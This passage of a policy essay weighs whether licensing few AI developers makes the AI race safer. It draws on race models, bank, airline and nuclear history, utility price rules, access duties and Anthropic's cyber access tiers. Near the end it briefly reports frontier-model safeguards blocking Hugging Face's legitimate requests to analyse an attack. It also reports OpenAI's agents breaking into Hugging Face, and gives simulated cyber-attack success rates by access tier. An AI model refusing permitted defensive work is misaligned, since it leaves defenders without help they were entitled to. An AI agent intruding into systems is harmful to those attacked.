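Later models give different results on the number of firms. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same pool of resources, more of it goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect the result to be bad for them, because a disaster would hurt them whether or not they took part. Below that number, giving each firm more resources makes the race safer, so a tax on computing power could do harm. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that the answer can be to combine policies that limit the number of competitors and then support the remaining ones. No other advice in this literature comes as close to recommending a closed group of firms that earn rents.

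One of the three co-authors had earlier reached almost the opposite result. In Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, every developer ends up with a product, but the least restrained one determines the risk for all of them. Two rivals are usually the most dangerous number, because with many rivals a slightly stronger product seldom changes who wins. In his model, the pressure to loosen restrictions is proportional to:

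(N − 1) × π / (N × (N + π))

Here *N* is the number of developers and *π* is the value of winning relative to the loss from a catastrophe. When *π* is 1, the pressure is 0.167 with two developers and 0.15 with four. When *π* is 3, it is 0.30 with two and 0.32 with four, so the pressure is no longer highest with two developers. Polborn's result therefore holds when the value of winning is small compared with the loss from a catastrophe, which is how most people who fear extinction would describe AI.

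*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) presents a numerical model of a race between laboratories, covering the period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing human scientists. Laboratories choose how much of their computing power to use for making AI models more capable. Slower research leaves more time for safety work, which makes every later AI model less dangerous.

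| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs under the best common limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three labs, common delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

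These percentages follow from Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the contest so that three labs would choose to spend half their computing power on research. With a starting risk of 25 percent, the best common limit lowers the risk to 4 percent. Under either assumption, a limit on pace reduces the risk far more than removing a competitor does. In the table, a one-year delay for three labs reduces the risk more than cutting their number to two.

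Fewer or better coordinated firms can also be too cautious together, or too slow to learn. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms that can release a product early or test it first. A strong first-mover advantage can make both release too soon. But if their products share the same flaws and testing is unreliable, each may wait for the other's release to reveal those flaws. Both may then hold back, even when they would earn more if both released early.

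### A licence can raise the prize

A licence that keeps newcomers out limits the number of firms. It also makes success worth more, because the winner can charge higher prices for longer.

The formula for the airlines' spending on extra flights also fits a race for a prize *V* among *n* equal firms, if each firm's chance of winning is its share of everything the firms spend. A firm that spends *x* out of a total *X* expects to gain *V* × *x*/*X* − *x*. It keeps spending until one more dollar brings back exactly one dollar, which happens when *V*(*X* − *x*)/*X*² = 1. Since the firms are equal, *X* is *nx*, and the total comes to:

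V × (n − 1) / n

Applied to a licence, this gives:

| Firms | Prize | Total spending | Spending per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $30 billion | $25 billion | $4.2 billion |
| 3 | $30 billion | $20 billion | $6.7 billion |
| 3 | $90 billion | $60 billion | $20 billion |

Halving the number of firms cuts total spending by only a fifth. If the prize also grows by more than a quarter, total spending rises, and if the prize triples, the industry spends 2.4 times as much as before. If most of the spending goes toward speed, the closed industry then races harder than the open one did.

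But this contest leaves out the danger. If a catastrophe would destroy the prize, a firm with a bigger prize also has more to lose. Gan's model includes this, and the outcome changes. A lab there accepts a month's delay only if the delay removes at least this much danger:

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × Π / (Π + N × B)

*N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, and *κ* measures how much an earlier arrival improves a lab's odds. *Π* is the prize for winning, and *B* is what each lab is worth even if it loses. With Gan's baseline values, four labs would wait only if each month of delay cut cumulative hazard by at least 10.6 percentage points. If a licence halved the number of labs to two and tripled *Π*, the threshold would fall to 6.6 points, so the two labs would be more willing to wait than the four despite the larger prize.

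So the contest formula is the better guide when an accident would mostly hurt other people and not the developer's profits, and Gan's is better when it would ruin the developer too.

In his formula, the effect of a licence's rents on risk also depends on whether a lab must win the race to earn them. With three labs, tripling the prize for winning raises the risk from 75 to 81 percent, while tripling what every lab earns regardless of who wins lowers it to 49 percent. This supports the argument for a closed club that secure profits make labs more careful, but only for profits that labs keep even if they lose.

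This result is awkward for antitrust, because dividing up customers is one way to make second place profitable. In Gan's model, labs that immediately publish every capability finding slow down to the pace of the best common limit, since none can get ahead and each lab's research adds to a danger they all share. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and publishing would also help foreign rivals, which the model omits. Still, sharing more research might slow the race without reducing competition as a cartel would.

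### When outsiders bear the harm

A developer with few rivals takes more of the industry's losses into account, but it has no more reason to consider losses to people outside the industry. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists biased software, job losses and major accidents among the harms that AI can do to outsiders.

Choi and colleagues find that a single developer chooses the release date that is best for society when two ratios are equal. The first is the uncompensated harm to others divided by the damages the developer pays, and the second is the benefit to its customers divided by its profit. Suppose an accident would do $100 billion of harm, of which the developer would pay $20 billion, and a safe model would earn it $10 billion and give customers another $40 billion of value. The uncompensated harm is $80 billion, so both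 ratios are 4. Leaving aside the option of more testing, the developer releases the model if the chance of an accident is below one in three, which is also the best limit for society.

Now suppose the developer joins a cartel and raises its prices. Its profit rises to $25 billion, and its customers' benefit falls to $20 billion. It will release the model at any risk below 56 percent, while the limit that is best for society drops to 31 percent. The higher profit makes the developer less careful because an accident would cost it no more than before.

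A developer's own risk has to be very large for that risk alone to deter it from cutting corners. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a simplified game in which a developer that always cuts corners may lose everything it has gained. It is stable for both developers to stay safe only if the chance of that loss is at least 52 percent, and it is stable for both to cut corners until the chance reaches 92 percent.

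### Holding back rewards whoever doesn't

A club can slow its own members, but the slower they go, the more an outsider gains by hurrying. Gan's contest formula gives a rough estimate. Suppose three licensees face an unlicensed developer that could finish in 24 months. If the licensees race and finish in 18 months, the outsider has about a 17 percent chance of winning. Its chance rises to 34 percent if they agree to take 30 months, and to 91 percent if they agree to take 69. A licensee that secretly breaks the limit gains in the same way.

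Restraint by one developer also achieves little. When one of Gan's three labs slows to the best common pace, the other two slow only partly, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, compared with 6 percent if all three slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that the staff who signed the slowdown statement in 2026 made this argument about their own employers.

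*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government to make them. In the model, a firm that stops can never restart. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see it and stop too. If it takes long enough for each to find out that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster. A firm also won't stop if it thinks its rival is probably the kind that never stops. Faster detection doesn't always help, since it also reduces what a firm loses by waiting for the other to stop first.

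In Fudenberg and Koh's later model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can pause while safety research catches up, then resume. Restraint is easier in the model when the danger is high, when safety research moves fast, and when firms care more about the future. It is harder if a firm can hide what its unreleased models can do, because that firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

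This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who consider knowledge about rivals dangerous. But in their model, a team learns how strong its rivals are and then makes a single choice, so it can work out exactly how much safety to give up. A firm that sees its rivals stop can respond by stopping too. A treaty body could therefore quickly tell licensees whether the others are keeping to a limit, without itself publishing a ranking of their unreleased models.

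Askell and colleagues list five things that help companies cooperate on safety: trust, large shared gains, small losses for a company that cooperates when others don't, small gains for one that cheats, and large shared losses if everyone cheats. A licence with inspections mainly affects the losses from cooperating alone and the gains from cheating. Barring new companies doesn't obviously affect any of the five, except that each company has fewer others to trust.

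### Banks with valuable charters

Banking provides the best-known evidence that profits make firms careful. A bank needs a government charter, and deposit insurance gives its depositors little reason to monitor it. Suppose a bank can earn $5 million from safe loans, or take a gamble that earns $15 million with 80 percent probability and otherwise ruins it. The gamble earns $12 million on average and the insurer pays for the losses, so a bank with nothing else to lose will gamble. If its charter is worth $50 million in future profits, the 20 percent chance of losing it costs the bank $10 million on average, and it will choose the safe loans.

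In 1990 the economist Michael Keeley tested this idea on large American bank holding companies from the early 1970s to 1986, when states were letting banks expand into each other's markets. He measured a bank's market power by the ratio of its assets' market value to their book value. This ratio fell as states removed their barriers. Banks with a higher ratio kept more capital to absorb losses. They also paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, so the depositors, who would lose money if the bank failed, evidently thought these banks safer.

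This study covered one country, where inflation, high interest rates and collapses in oil and property prices also hurt banks in the 1980s. Annual failures rose from a handful to about 200 in that decade. Better-run banks may also have had both higher market values and lower risk, without one causing the other.

John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló published the main objection in 2005. A bank with few competitors charges its borrowers more, and borrowers who pay more take bigger risks. Suppose a borrower can choose between a project that returns 10 percent for certain and one that has a 60 percent chance of returning 14 percent and otherwise fails, leaving the bank with the loss. At an interest rate of 3 percent, the safe project earns the borrower 7 percent after interest and the risky one averages 6.6 percent. At a rate of 6 percent, the safe project earns 4 percent and the risky one averages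 4.8 percent, so the borrower does better on average by choosing the risky project.

With Abu Al Jalal, they later tested this on about 2,500 American banks in small rural markets and about 2,700 banks in 134 countries outside the Western industrial world. In both samples, banks were more likely to fail in more concentrated markets. Other economists have since shown that the two mechanisms can work together, so that some competition is safer than very little or a great deal.

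Keeley's mechanism carries over to AI only if developers lose their licences after accidents. A bank closes if its gambles fail, but an AI developer might keep most of its customers even after its model helped somebody break into a hospital's computers. A regulator could supply the missing penalty by suspending licences after serious failures, but it would be more reluctant to do so if there were fewer licensed developers. Boyd and De Nicoló's mechanism has a counterpart in AI. If licensed developers charge high prices, some customers will switch to cheaper models that no regulator has examined.

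### Airlines before and after 1978

In a 1990 paper, the economist Nancy Rose studied 35 large American airlines using data from 1957 to 1986. Airlines with lower profits later had more accidents and incidents, mainly among the smaller carriers. Profits made little difference for the largest airlines.

This supports part of the argument for secure profits, since an airline short of cash may put off maintenance or hire less experienced pilots. But it doesn't support closed entry, because the trunk airlines competed away their profits even when entry was closed. A regulator that wanted the effect Rose found would have had to protect profits as well as restrict entry.

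When Congress opened the airline industry to competition in 1978, many people feared that lower fares would make flying more dangerous. The rate of fatal accidents on large airlines kept falling, as it had for decades, and was clearly lower in the 1980s than in the 1970s. Better aircraft and navigation explain much of the decline, so it doesn't prove that competition made flying safer, but it makes it unlikely that competition did great harm. Economists disagreed about whether the new airlines were less safe than the established ones. Arnold Barnett and Mary Higgins found that new airlines flying jets had a considerably worse record, though the result depended on a few crashes. Adib Kanafani and Theodore Keeler looked at a wider set of safety measures and found no such gap.

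Deregulation changed which airlines could fly and what they could charge, but as the number of airlines rose, the Federal Aviation Administration continued to certify aircraft, pilots and airlines to minimum standards. Askell and colleagues think that rules and liability of this kind explain why drug companies, which also gain by being first, don't race to the bottom. A crash also endangers an airline's own passengers, and the airline loses an aircraft and often some customers. The people most at risk from a dangerous AI model may have no dealings with its developer, so the airlines' record is better evidence for the value of a minimum standard than for the safety of competition without one.

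### Reactors that had to compete

From the late 1990s, several American states let power companies compete, and utilities sold about half the country's nuclear reactors to independent producers. Until then, regulators had set electricity prices to cover the utilities' costs. The new owners earned the market price for their electricity, so critics feared they would skimp on safety.

Catherine Hausman's 2014 study compared the reactors that changed hands with those that did not, before and after the sales. This comparison removes the effect of outside events, such as a new federal rule, that affected both groups alike. Safety did not get worse at the reactors that changed hands, judging by measures such as unplanned shutdowns, fires, enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation, and on some measures it improved. An earlier study by Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that competition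 and the accompanying mergers raised the reactors' output by about 10 percent, mainly because they were out of service less.

The two results probably have a common cause. Under market prices, the owner loses the income when a reactor breaks down, so careful maintenance served both safety and profit. Two other things helped: most of the buyers already ran several reactors, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could still shut down any plant.

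Hausman's study is better evidence about incentives than about the number of rivals. No reactor owner could capture the market by being first, and selling a megawatt-hour a month before a competitor brought no special advantage. No reactor in either group melted down, so the comparison covers small failures and provides little evidence about rare disasters. For AI, the question is whether the faults that make a model dangerous also make it less useful. An assistant that deletes a customer's files loses business, but one that gives good help with everything, including building a weapon, may sell very well.

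### Inspectors from other power stations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. By the end of that year, American utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their plants. Its teams, which include engineers on loan from other utilities, visit each plant about every two years, watch people work, and grade the plant. The institute does not publish the grades, but chief executives learn each other's at a yearly meeting, and the industry's mutual insurer considers them when setting premiums.

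Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on the institute *Hostages of Each Other*. The utilities believed that another serious accident at any plant could close all of them, and federal law made every reactor owner help pay any accident damages that exceeded the insurance, so each had a direct financial reason to care how the others ran their plants. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by 1990. The government had also tightened its rules after the accident, so the institute was responsible for only part of the decline.

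The institute also needed the government's backing. Its inspectors had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then pressed the utility's board, and the utility's top executives left.

In the institute's early years, the utilities were regional monopolies that did not compete for customers, so a plant manager lost no competitive advantage by showing a visiting engineer how he worked. This fits the claim that firms without rivals find it easier to cooperate on safety. But the institute continued after the reactor sales, when many owners were competing to sell power, and Hausman's results show no sign that it stopped being effective.

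Like reactor operators, AI developers share an interest in preventing accidents, because an accident at one would probably bring restrictions on all of them. But they have more to hide, since a visiting engineer from a rival could learn how a laboratory trains its models, which is worth far more than a reactor's maintenance schedule. A treaty body could use permanent inspectors instead of staff on loan from members, keep them away from prices and release plans, and send every inspection grade to the regulator. If only members could see the grades, they would know which competitor was in trouble, and outsiders could not check that the inspections were strict.

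### Prices, pace and safety practice

The case for letting AI developers collude depends on what they agree on. The evidence for letting them agree on prices is weak. Keeley's findings on banks and Rose's on smaller airlines suggest that profits can pay for care, but the trunk airlines used the money from high fares to fly emptier planes, and a price agreement adds nothing to what a developer loses if its model hurts strangers. If a regulator wants licensees to have something at stake, it can require them to hold insurance or post a bond that they forfeit after an accident. That would put their existing profits at risk without giving them a reason to meet about prices.

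An agreement on pace has much stronger support in theory, but almost none from experience. In the models, a limit binding every frontier developer reduces the danger more than one developer's restraint does, though the size of the reduction depends on assumed numbers. The models don't require developers to fix prices as well. Gan notes that a common limit on research leaves more computing power for serving customers, though his model has no prices and can't show whether customers would gain overall. In a competitive market, the extra supply should push prices down for a given level of capability. If prices rose during a pause while data centres stood idle, a regulator would have good reason to suspect that the developers had agreed on more than pace.

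Agreements on safety practice have the best record, provided they set a minimum, unlike the car makers' agreement on tank sizes, which set a ceiling. Askell and colleagues say companies can stop competing to spend less on safety while still competing on research. Felstead also suggests sharing computing power for safety work. This would let a smaller laboratory run tests it could not otherwise afford, which could help a newcomer qualify for a licence and make its models safer.

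## Price and access duties for a closed group of providers

High prices do little to make developers careful when an accident would mostly hurt other people, so a licensing club's customers would need some protection from those prices. Governments that closed an industry have usually regulated the firms inside it as utilities. American telephone and electricity companies got protected territories, and in return regulators limited their prices and required them to serve everyone. Regulation can fail, as fare control did with the trunk airlines, which spent the extra money on half-empty flights. AI may be even harder to regulate, since the product changes every few months.

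### Is AI a natural monopoly?

The usual reason for utility regulation is natural monopoly, in which one firm can supply a whole market at lower cost than several could. Suppose a model costs $10 billion a year to train and $1 per million tokens to run, where tokens are the word fragments developers charge for. One firm selling 10 quadrillion tokens a year covers its costs at $2 per million. If three firms each train a model and split the same sales equally, each must charge $4 per million to cover its costs.

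The law professor Tejas Narechania argued in 2022 that some machine-learning services are natural monopolies. He and Ganesh Sitaraman later proposed governing AI with the tools of utility law, including duties to treat customers equally and limits on entering neighbouring businesses. In 2024, RAND researchers also pointed to the high cost of training a model and the low cost of serving each extra user. But *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, from the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research group, notes that 16 laboratories had passed GPT-4 by November 2024. It also argues that, unlike a social network, a model doesn't become more valuable to people because others use it.

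The 16 laboratories had only caught up with a 2023 model, so they are weak evidence about how many firms the frontier can support. But the $4 price is also misleading, because the example treats the three models as interchangeable, and customers benefit from having different models to choose from.

If AI is not a natural monopoly, a cap on licences would itself cause high prices, and the simplest remedy would be to issue more licences. Price regulation makes sense only if issuing more licences would be unsafe.

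### Cost plus a permitted return

Under cost-of-service regulation, the regulator adds up a firm's costs and lets it collect enough to cover them:

allowed revenue = operating cost + depreciation + (permitted return × capital base)

The capital base is what the firm has invested and not yet written off. Suppose an AI provider has $50 billion of data centres, which it writes off at $10 billion a year, and spends $15 billion a year on electricity, staff and other running costs. If the regulator permits a 10 percent return, the provider may collect $30 billion a year, made up of $15 billion for running costs, $10 billion for write-offs and a $5 billion return on the capital base. If it sells 10 quadrillion tokens that year, its average price is $3 per million.

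In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed that, under this rule, a firm profits from every extra dollar of capital, useful or not, if the permitted return is higher than investors require. Suppose investors would accept 8 percent, so the provider earns a surplus of $1 billion a year. If it builds another $10 billion of data centres that nobody needs, its customers pay about $3 billion a year more and its surplus rises by $200 million. If its researchers instead find a way to serve the same customers with half the equipment, its surplus eventually falls to $500 million.

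Economists who tested this theory on American electricity companies in the 1970s got mixed results. Regulators can refuse to count investments they consider wasteful, but waste would be hard to identify in AI, since idle chips might be waiting for the next model and a failed training run may have been a reasonable gamble. The rule would also work against a safety licence, because it would reward licensees for buying more computing power, which most of the proposed licences monitor or limit.

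### Capping the price of a changing product

A price cap limits what a firm charges and lets it keep whatever it saves:

next year's price = this year's price × (1 + inflation − X)

*X* is the yearly productivity gain that the regulator expects. The British economist Stephen Littlechild recommended this rule for British Telecom, and *X* was 3 percent when the government sold the company to investors in 1984. The company had no reason to invest more capital than it needed, because extra spending did not raise the cap until the next review.

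With inflation at 3 percent and *X* at 5 percent, a price cap of $3 per million tokens falls to $2.82 after three years. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the price of a given level of performance was falling by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the task. Even if the price fell only tenfold a year, performance that costs $3 today would cost a third of a cent in three years, and the cap would allow a price more than 800 times higher. A larger *X* would not solve the problem, because nobody knows in advance whether the fall will be ninefold or 900-fold.

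A new model has no earlier price on which to base a cap. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected partners. That was five times the price of its best public model at the time. A regulator would have had to decide how much of the difference reflected cost, quality or scarcity. A provider can also comply with a cap on the price per token while serving a weaker version of the model, or one that uses more tokens for each answer.

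A narrower cap would be more practical. It would bar licensees from raising the price of a model already on sale and require them to keep it available for, say, a year. This would protect businesses that have built products around the model, which are the easiest customers to exploit.

Free open models already limit what developers can charge for older capabilities. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that the best open Chinese models trail the closed frontier on cyber tasks by four to seven months. A year-long price review would therefore often end after open models had matched the capability under review, unless the licensing treaty had banned those models.

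### What a duty to serve requires

An access duty obliges a firm to serve all qualified customers or rivals on non-discriminatory terms. The US Communications Act of 1934 put such a duty on telephone companies, which had to provide service on reasonable request, file their charges publicly, and avoid unreasonable discrimination. For AI, equal treatment would have to cover price, speed, usage limits and when customers get a new model.

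Private discounts are the kind of cheating that breaks up cartels. Requiring licensees to publish every contract would therefore make a cartel easier to maintain, because each could see at once when another had undercut it. Licensees could instead publish their list prices and access terms, and file individual discounts confidentially with the regulator.

The duty also needs a ban on favouring the provider's own applications. Suppose a provider charges an independent coding tool $15 a month per user for model access. The tool spends another $8 per user on staff and servers, so it must charge at least $23. The provider sells a similar tool for $20. It also spends $8, but supplying the model costs it only $5, so it makes $7 a month on each user, while an equally efficient rival would lose $3 at that price. Regulators can prevent this by requiring the provider to charge its own tool the same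 $15. The provider would then have to raise its tool's price to $23 or cut the access charge to $12.

In 2025 Anthropic cut off Windsurf, a coding tool that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) argues that US antitrust law is unlikely to stop this kind of conduct. The Supreme Court held in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) that even a monopolist generally has no duty to help its rivals. Brookings proposes a ban on unreasonable discrimination between similar customers. Ramzanali and Rajan's *AI Neutrality* (2026), which uses Windsurf as its case study, also proposes neutrality duties.

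### OpenAI and Cursor

In August 2026 SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, another coding tool. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX wanted a coding agent to compete with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. On August 28 OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on November 12 and would not provide new ones, such as Astra, before then.

OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explained that OpenAI could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms. Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. Twitter and xAI now belong to SpaceX. OpenAI could cancel its contract with Cursor within a limited time after Cursor changed owners.

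OpenAI would also have gained commercially. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) concluded that the withdrawal turned model access into "a competitive instrument" and strengthened Codex, although developers could still connect Cursor to OpenAI's models through their own accounts.

OpenAI then let access continue past November 12 and on December 2 announced a new agreement covering its GPT-6 models, including Astra, according to bdnews24's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Grok Build is Cursor's new name. The agreement includes stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that OpenAI did not explain the reversal and that the protections remain undisclosed.

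Under an access duty, OpenAI would have had to show that Cursor had broken a published term or was likely to, and that no milder measure would work. In its August statement, OpenAI accused Musk's other companies, which is relevant evidence about a new owner, but it did not accuse Cursor. The December agreement suggests that a milder measure existed, though OpenAI had also improved its own safeguards by then.

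The dispute ended without a regulator, and if it had continued, Cursor could have offered other developers' models. In a closed market, a tool that lost access would have fewer alternatives, and each remaining licensee might have its own coding tool to protect.

### What AT&T had to share

AT&T ran most of the American telephone system under price regulation and a duty to serve the public, but it bought its equipment from its own subsidiary, Western Electric. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate them. It argued that without competition in equipment, regulators could not control telephone rates effectively, because whatever Western Electric charged became part of AT&T's costs. Regulators would face the same difficulty in controlling an AI laboratory's prices if it rented computing power from the cloud company that owned it.

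The 1956 decree that settled the case let AT&T keep Western Electric. In return, AT&T had to license nearly 8,000 existing Bell System patents royalty-free, license future patents at reasonable royalties, and stay out of most businesses other than regulated communications.

*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compared later inventions that built on Bell patents with those that built on closely matched patents from other companies. Free licensing led to a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. In a 2017 working paper, Watzinger and colleagues estimated the increase at 17 percent and attributed most of it to young and small companies.

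The difference between industries likely arose because new makers of telephone equipment could use Bell's patents for free but still had few customers. AT&T's operating companies bought from Western Electric. In other industries, newcomers had open markets, and the decree kept AT&T from competing with them. The 17 percent may therefore be due to both the free patents and AT&T's absence.

Free licences on older AI models or safety methods would probably help companies that build applications more than companies that want to compete with the licensees. A competitor would also need chips and customers that the licensees did not control.

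### Claude Mythos and its chosen users

Anthropic's decision to withhold a frontier model from most customers for safety reasons is the best recent test of an access duty. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, announced on April 7, 2026, describes Claude Mythos Preview as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. In June it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, according to the Free Press Journal.

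Madhavi Singh argued in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that the project could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act. Google can use Mythos to secure its browser while smaller rivals cannot, and CrowdStrike has a tool that smaller security firms lack. Singh thought the criteria for choosing members were unclear, and that members could compete less if they shared technical information privately among themselves.

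Her legal argument depends on who decided to exclude the others. Section 1 would apply if the partners had agreed to keep rivals out, but if Anthropic alone chose its customers, its refusal to serve others is usually lawful. Anthropic loosened its confidentiality terms in May, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*, so partners can tell outsiders about the flaws they find. This answers part of the objection to private information-sharing, but outsiders still could not use Mythos to check their own code.

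Her economic argument is stronger. Partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, so access was clearly valuable. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports Anthropic's estimate that, for most of the partners added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That is a sensible way to choose whom to protect first, but it favours companies that are already large.

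Singh wanted the consortium to ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. The department could use the process to limit what members share and how long their exclusive access lasts. It issued several such letters quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Vetted customers and outside appeals

A duty to serve everyone conflicts with withholding dangerous capabilities. Anthropic tries to reconcile the two with three levels of access, announced on October 6 in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The table gives the rules and test results reported in Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). In the tests, Claude Opus 5.5 made 50 attempts at simulated cyber operations at each level.

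| Access | Permitted work | Review | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Code review, patching known flaws | None | 0 of 50 |
| Defense | Investigating attacks, analysing malware | A few days | 4 of 50 |
| Red Team | Authorised simulated attacks | A few weeks | 34 of 50 |
| Specialized | Testing power grids, flight systems and similar | Jointly with the US government | Not reported |

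These levels match the danger of the work more closely than a single list of partners does, and many more companies can apply. But existing Glasswing members move to the highest level without reapproval for the models they already use, much as the 1938 Act spared established airlines the test that newcomers faced. Individual researchers cannot get Red Team Access at all. The results also show the value of approval, since a security firm with only Defense Access often could not do the work of a competitor with Red Team Access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes this as a new centre of power in the industry.

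A provider has good reason to refuse access more often than is best for the public. Suppose it would earn $100,000 a year from a small security firm whose work would prevent $5 million of damage. There is a 1-in-10,000 chance that somebody misuses the firm's access and causes $5 billion of harm, of which the provider would bear $2 billion. The expected harm is $500,000, a tenth of the damage the firm would prevent, so the public gains if the provider accepts the firm. But the provider's expected loss is $200,000, twice what it would earn, so it refuses. If the firm also competes with the provider's security product, the provider gains even more from refusing.

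Refusals can also leave defenders without help. The Manhattan Institute reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the safeguards on frontier models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help analysing the attack. Hugging Face completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model.

Telephone history suggests a way to correct this. AT&T used to forbid customers to attach other companies' devices to its lines, saying it was protecting the service. In 1956 a federal appeals court rejected its ban on the Hush-A-Phone, a plastic cup that kept others in the room from overhearing a call. In 1968 the Federal Communications Commission opened the network to outside devices that did no harm. In the 1970s it adopted technical standards that any manufacturer could meet, so AT&T no longer decided which competing devices were safe.

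An AI regulator could similarly publish the conditions for each level of access, set a deadline for decisions, and hear appeals from rejected applicants. The provider would explain its refusal to reviewers with security clearance, so it would not have to publish details that help attackers. The reviewers would also need a standard for judging refusals. *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* (Abbott, 2026) would deny antitrust protection to access rules that exclude others without a technical or investment-based justification. Under that standard, Anthropic could refuse a firm because its security was poor, but not because it was small.

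Access duties are harder to apply to international customers, because the US government helps choose who gets the highest level of access. *'Way out of line'* (Hale, 2026) reports that the government's June restrictions on foreign access to Anthropic's models led to a lawsuit. A treaty could let a panel from several member countries hear appeals from foreign applicants, but Washington would probably insist on a veto over access to the most dangerous tools.

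### Open weights in exchange for an exemption

The Manhattan Institute proposes that laboratories seeking an antitrust safe harbour, so that they can cooperate on safety and on preventing theft, should have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. Any company with servers could then sell access to it, and competition among these companies would push the price towards the cost of computing.

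As price regulation, this has advantages over the two utility rules. Nobody has to estimate a provider's costs or decide what a new model is worth, and the limit on prices for older capabilities falls as the published models improve.

The institute admits that only a narrow range of models would be both strong enough to beat Chinese ones and safe enough to publish. By its figures, an American model released more than about seven months behind the frontier would be no better on cyber tasks than the models Chinese companies already publish. But seven months after Project Glasswing began, many organisations were still repairing flaws that Mythos had found. A predictable schedule would also put pressure on evaluators to pass models, because a failed model would leave a gap in it. If they passed a dangerous model by mistake, nobody could recall the published copies.

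Participation would be voluntary, and the laboratory with the largest lead would have the least to gain from it. The schedule could become a cartel agreement if the laboratories drew it up together, since each would learn when its rivals planned to release models and how capable those models would be. Each laboratory should therefore file its own schedule with the regulator.

### Who would set the prices?

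No international body has the power to set what private companies charge customers worldwide. The International Civil Aviation Organization never had that power, and national governments had to approve IATA's fares. The European Union has capped what mobile operators charge travellers since 2007, but it has a legislature and courts that can enforce its rules against companies, and an AI treaty body would probably have neither.

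An international body can still judge prices that it has no power to set. In the late 1990s, many members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promised that their dominant telephone companies would connect foreign carriers' calls on non-discriminatory terms and at cost-based prices. The United States complained that Telmex, the dominant Mexican company, was charging American carriers too much. Mexican rules made every carrier in the country charge the price that Telmex negotiated, and divided incoming calls among them. In 2004 a WTO panel found that the prices were not based on cost and that the rules amounted to price-fixing and market-sharing. The panel rejected Mexico's defence that its own law required the conduct, although a similar argument later succeeded for the Chinese vitamin exporters in an American court.

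That case took almost four years from the first formal complaint, long enough for several generations of AI models to be replaced. Comparing a licensee's terms for two similar customers should take much less time than estimating its costs. A treaty could therefore leave price limits to national regulators and limit the international body to quick rulings on discrimination and refusals of access. A government that did not want its developers to serve a particular country could still disguise the refusal as a safety decision, so the panel would need access to the evidence behind it.

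## What the cases share, and the rules that would keep entry open

Price and access duties protect a closed group's customers but don't let new competitors in. The earlier cases are the best available evidence on how groups of competitors close themselves to newcomers and what opens them again.

| Case | Who limited entry | Who monitored members | What members fixed | Who could sue | How outsiders got in | How long it lasted |
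|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline fare conferences | Governments, through air treaties | IATA inspectors, with fines | Fares and in-flight service | Hardly anyone, because of antitrust immunity | Charter airlines and non-members charged less | About 60 years |
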